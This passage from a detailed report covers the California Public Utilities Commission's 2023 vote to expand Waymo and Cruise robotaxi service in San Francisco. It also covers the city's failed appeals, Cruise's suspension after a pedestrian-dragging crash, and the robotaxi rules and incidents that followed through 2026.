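The CPUC deferred to the DMV's approvals and the 2020 rules instead of shrinking the service areas or capping the fleets. Its drafts had "encouraged" the companies to be thoughtful about how they operated, which the CPUC changed to "expected" in the final versions.

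The CPUC accepted much of what the city had reported. It called unplanned stops and bad encounters with emergency crews "concerning" and said they created hazards. But it found that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome. It said better facts should be gathered in the separate work that its *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling on Development of New Data Reporting Requirements* had begun in May.

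The CPUC gave a similar answer on the environment. In 2021 it had called the effects of robotaxis "far too speculative" to review and promised to revisit the issue in a later phase, using data from the new service. It now refused to open that phase early because it still needed the data.

The CPUC encouraged Los Angeles to take part in the rulemaking on data reporting but refused the city's request for permitting power. It said it would not hand its authority to cities "through its rulemaking or otherwise". It replied that cities could enforce the Vehicle Code. However, they still could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation.

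San Francisco called this approach "backwards". The CPUC had admitted that its reporting rules might not provide enough information to spot safety problems, so the city argued that it should fix the rules and collect the data before deciding. The city also cited a 2011 case in which the CPUC threw out its own approval of a power line in Ventura County, partly because the advice letter process had left important issues such as fire risk unexamined. Neither resolution addresses that example.

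The city had the better argument about the evidence. It could hardly have produced the systematic data that the CPUC wanted while the companies kept their records confidential. Both companies were already giving free driverless rides all over the city, so the CPUC could have delayed the expansion and still gathered data by requiring reports on those cars.

But better data might not have changed the decision, because the 2020 rules set no limit on stalled cars. The city needed a new rule, so the CPUC had a legitimate reason for its referral to the rulemaking. It could still have delayed the vote until the new rules were ready, since it had already postponed the vote twice. Instead, it approved the permits and relied on its power to change or suspend them later, which left other people on the street to bear the risk in the meantime.

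## The August 10 hearing, the vote and what followed

The commissioners heard about six and a half hours of public comment before they voted on August 10, according to Mission Local (2023). Courthouse News (2023) counted more than 100 speakers but reported that the debate lasted four hours. Neither outlet counted how many speakers were for or against the expansion. Mission Local called the testimony mixed. Taylor reported in *Victory for fledgling robotaxi industry* (2023) that a Cruise spokesperson insisted many comments were supportive.

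### Who came to speak

Both sides rallied on the steps of the CPUC's building before the hearing. Supporters wore yellow shirts reading "Safer Roads for All", the name of a campaign by Waymo and its partners, according to Local News Matters (2023). The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance held up a picture of a dog run over by a car, because a Waymo had killed a dog earlier that year. The supporters in yellow shirts then packed the auditorium, but since a company had organized them, the full room was a poor guide to what San Franciscans thought.

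Unions disagreed about jobs, largely according to whose members stood to gain. An electrical workers' local and a janitors' local spoke in favor of the expansion, and both had signed labor agreements with Cruise by the day of the vote. The two locals said in a press release that the company would employ "dozens of workers" to build and staff its charging sites. The Teamsters, the California Labor Federation and another local of the janitors' parent union opposed it. The federation and about a dozen unions had written to the CPUC the day before, asking it to wait for more safety evidence and a better idea of how many workers would lose their jobs. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers told the commissioners that they expected to lose theirs.

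Among the other opponents, one resident complained that nobody had voted for hundreds of these cars and wanted the money spent on public transit. Cyrus Hall, an engineer, thought the companies should pause service until they had fixed the glitches, and said that a pedestrian cannot make eye contact with a robot. Matthew Lewis, from Berkeley, expected more congestion, and pointed out that San Francisco limits the number of taxis for that reason. Most of these objections were about whether the city should have robotaxis, or how many, questions the CPUC had left out of the permit test in 2020.

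Disabled people spoke on both sides. Blind riders described being turned away by drivers because of their service dogs and being harassed on public transit. Tim Elder, president of the National Federation of the Blind of California, wanted the service to expand "responsibly". Others feared that, without a driver, they could not get out of a car or find help if something went wrong. Jessica Felix, vice chair of the city's Paratransit Coordinating Council, said that the cars did not comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act. A blind passenger may be able to use an ordinary car, but many wheelchair users need a ramp, and the CPUC did not require either company to provide one. The city made that complaint in *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023).

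Some women, LGBTQ people and people of color supported robotaxis because human drivers had treated them badly, according to WardsAuto (2023). Drivers had left one speaker, who identified as gender-nonconforming, on the side of the street by refusing to open the car. This was probably the supporters' most distinctive argument, because it did not depend on whether the cars crashed less often.

It is unclear whether anyone from Safe Street Rebel testified. Press reports of the hearing do not identify any speaker as a member, but members protested in masks and gave interviews anonymously, so one could easily have spoken without mentioning the group. The group had urged residents to take part, and Courthouse News printed its statement asking the city to invest in public transportation instead of more self-driving cars.

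### How the commissioners voted

The commissioners voted separately on Waymo and Cruise, with the same result. The reasons below come from Mission Local, Local News Matters, The Verge and Consumer Watchdog's *The California Public Utilities Commission Oks Driverless Expansion Despite Incomplete Safety Record*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that opposed the permits.

| Commissioner | Vote | Stated reason |
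|---|---|---|
| Alice Reynolds, president | Yes | The resolutions were consistent with the CPUC's requirements |
| John Reynolds | Yes | The DMV regulates driving safety; the technology could make roads safer; opponents' data lacked rigor |
| Darcie Houck | Yes | The DMV could revoke its permits if something went wrong, and the CPUC could limit fleets or revoke its own |
| Genevieve Shiroma | No | A vote was premature until the companies explained their unexpected stops and how they would avoid interfering at emergency scenes |
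| Karen Douglas | Absent | |

Shiroma asked colleagues to postpone the vote until November 1. She argued that the absence of an injury or death so far "isn't the end of the inquiry". John Reynolds agreed that the CPUC did "not yet have the data" to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but he thought the vote should go ahead because judging the driving was the DMV's job.

No commissioner mentions the cones in any of these accounts. Shiroma's reasons for voting no closely matched the fire department's complaints from three days earlier.

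### The former Cruise lawyer

John Reynolds had worked at the CPUC from 2013 to 2019, then as a lawyer for Cruise until 2021. He returned to the CPUC as a commissioner in 2022. Several speakers objected to his voting on his former employer's permit. Consumer Watchdog accused him of doing "the bidding of his former corporate employer".

Reynolds replied that he had stayed out of votes on self-driving cars for a year and could now use his "familiarity with this emerging technology". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the year began with his appointment to the commission. Bob Stern, who co-wrote California's Political Reform Act of 1974, told Mission Local that Reynolds could legally vote because the law barred him for only one year.

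The objection was still reasonable as a matter of public trust. With Douglas away, his recusal would have left two votes in favor, one short of a majority of the five-member commission, and might have forced another delay. But there is little sign that his background changed the commission's view. Staff had recommended approval in May, and two commissioners without his history at Cruise voted the same way.

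Safe Street Rebel posted its response that night. It wrote that the companies had won "with a captured regulator", meaning one that serves the industry it is supposed to control. It said more cars would bring more problems "and of course, more cones". The group did not say in the post whether it was referring to Reynolds.

### The city's appeals

On August 16, the city asked the CPUC to suspend both approvals while it prepared a request for a rehearing. A party seeking a suspension has to show, among other things, that it would suffer serious harm without one and would probably win. The city argued in the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023) that the CPUC had abused its discretion by not tying approval to the cars' performance, and that it should have reviewed the environmental effects of several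 thousand more of them. Cruise objected that the decision followed months of public input, including support from accessibility groups and labor unions, according to SFist (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine thought the city was unlikely to win either the suspension or a rehearing, and the motion did not delay the permits.

The city filed its two requests for rehearing on September 11. Because a rehearing is meant to correct legal errors, the city could not just ask the commissioners to reweigh the evidence. It objected to the advice letter process and argued that the CPUC had failed in its legal duty to protect the public as well as passengers. It also argued that the CPUC had violated the California Environmental Quality Act by skipping an environmental review.

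The CPUC denied the request for a rehearing on Waymo on November 8, although it changed how the resolution treated environmental law, according to the CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024). By then the DMV had suspended Cruise, so the dispute over Cruise's permit no longer mattered much in practice. The city went to court over Waymo alone on December 11. Under state law, its environmental claims went to the California Supreme Court, where they were still pending in October 2024, and the rest went to the Court of Appeal.

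At oral argument in November 2024, the city told the Court of Appeal that "there are no guardrails" on Waymo's service (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). Three justices ruled for the CPUC on January 14, 2025. The legal test strongly favored the commission. According to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a case summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the court could overturn the commission's findings only if "no reasonable person" could have reached them.

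The justices found it reasonable for the CPUC to focus on passengers and leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. They accepted the advice letter process because the 2020 rules called for it. They also thought the record of few and fairly minor incidents was enough to support the CPUC's finding that Waymo had a "good safety record". The city's injury rate did not persuade them because it relied on too little data and ignored differences such as whether people were driving in rural areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). The CPUC had found much the same faults in 2023.

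Perkins Coie also reports that nobody, including the city, had challenged the 2020 rules. The court presumably meant that nobody had sued, since two city agencies had asked the CPUC to reconsider those rules in December 2020. The ruling left the city bound by a policy adopted almost three years before the vote. The court's test was so lenient that finding the approval lawful did not settle whether it was wise.

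Los Angeles also challenged a robotaxi expansion without success. In January 2024, Waymo applied to extend its paid service to parts of Los Angeles and San Mateo counties. Five parties protested and 81 wrote in support. Because this was an expansion, CPUC staff could approve it without a vote, and did so on March 1. The commissioners upheld the approval in June. In October they rejected Los Angeles's request for a rehearing, saying the 2020 rules applied anywhere in California and did not require a new inquiry for each city. State senator Dave Cortese proposed a bill to give local governments more control, but set it aside while San Francisco's appeal was pending, according to Government Technology.

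### What stopped Cruise

The DMV and General Motors ended Cruise's service, for reasons that had nothing to do with the city's appeals.

The day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach. The company blamed overloaded wireless networks during a music festival. On August 17, a Cruise car collided with a fire department vehicle that was heading to an emergency with its lights and sirens on. The city wrote in its rehearing request that the Cruise car had failed to yield as the law required.

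The next day, the DMV announced that it was investigating "recent concerning incidents" and asked Cruise to cut its active fleet in half until the investigation was finished. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. It had told the CPUC on August 7 that it was running about 100 by day and 300 at night. The DMV cited public safety and did not mention protests.

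On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, mainly because it judged that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the initial stop, leaving out the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. The suspension also took away Cruise's authority to carry passengers under its CPUC permit. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC a $112,500 penalty for failing to give it full information about the crash.

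Houck had argued that regulators could act later, and the DMV did so within eleven weeks of the vote. Shiroma's warning about waiting for an injury also proved right. But a delay until November 1 would not necessarily have prevented the crash, since it would only have kept Cruise from charging for more of its rides.

Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public in San Francisco. On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Neither the DMV's stated reasons for the suspension nor General Motors' stated reasons for ending funding included the cone protests.

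### Robotaxis in San Francisco by late 2026

Waymo grew far beyond the 250 cars it had in San Francisco at the time of the vote. By January 2026, it was providing tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day across California, its lawyer told the CPUC (*Prehearing Conference*, 2026). Its cars could still get stuck in large numbers. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city, and so many Waymos sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do that the requests backed up. Some cars stopped and added to the congestion. The judge running the conference asked how many had stopped, but Waymo's lawyer said the number was confidential.

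On July 4, 2026, Waymos contributed to gridlock around the city's fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 people. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had earlier backed a permit for Waymo at San Francisco's airport, wrote to the state's transportation secretary asking for stricter rules. He wanted a working method for emergency crews to take over a car, more openness around major events, and proof that the companies could handle large emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, a Bay Area member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, as Pho reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). In November, Waymo had to stop driving on freeways after videos showed its cars making dangerous maneuvers on Interstate 280, according to Gazetteer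 SF's *Alphabet has rescinded Waymos' freeway privileges* (2026).

The CPUC now has a separate rulemaking on robotaxis. Commissioner Matthew Baker, who leads it, listed passenger safety as the first priority and wanted data requirements that would not unduly burden companies. The 2020 rules are still in use. CPUC staff cited them in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August 2026.

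San Francisco has got some of what it asked for in 2023, mostly on data and enforcement. The CPUC held a workshop on reporting in June 2023, and in November 2024 it adopted new reporting rules that cover stopped cars. Waymo's answer about the power failure shows that the public still may not see the numbers. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, partly fixed the problem with traffic tickets by allowing police, since July 2026, to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. But the CPUC did not adopt the city's central requests, which were to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours and to let fleets grow only in steps.

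There is little sign that Safe Street Rebel still campaigns against robotaxis. People concerned about the CPUC's oversight rallied before the January 2026 conference, and the judge noted that some of them would be speaking. Safe Street Rebel was not on the speakers' list, where the critics were the city attorney's office, unions representing gig workers, and the Taxi Workers Alliance.
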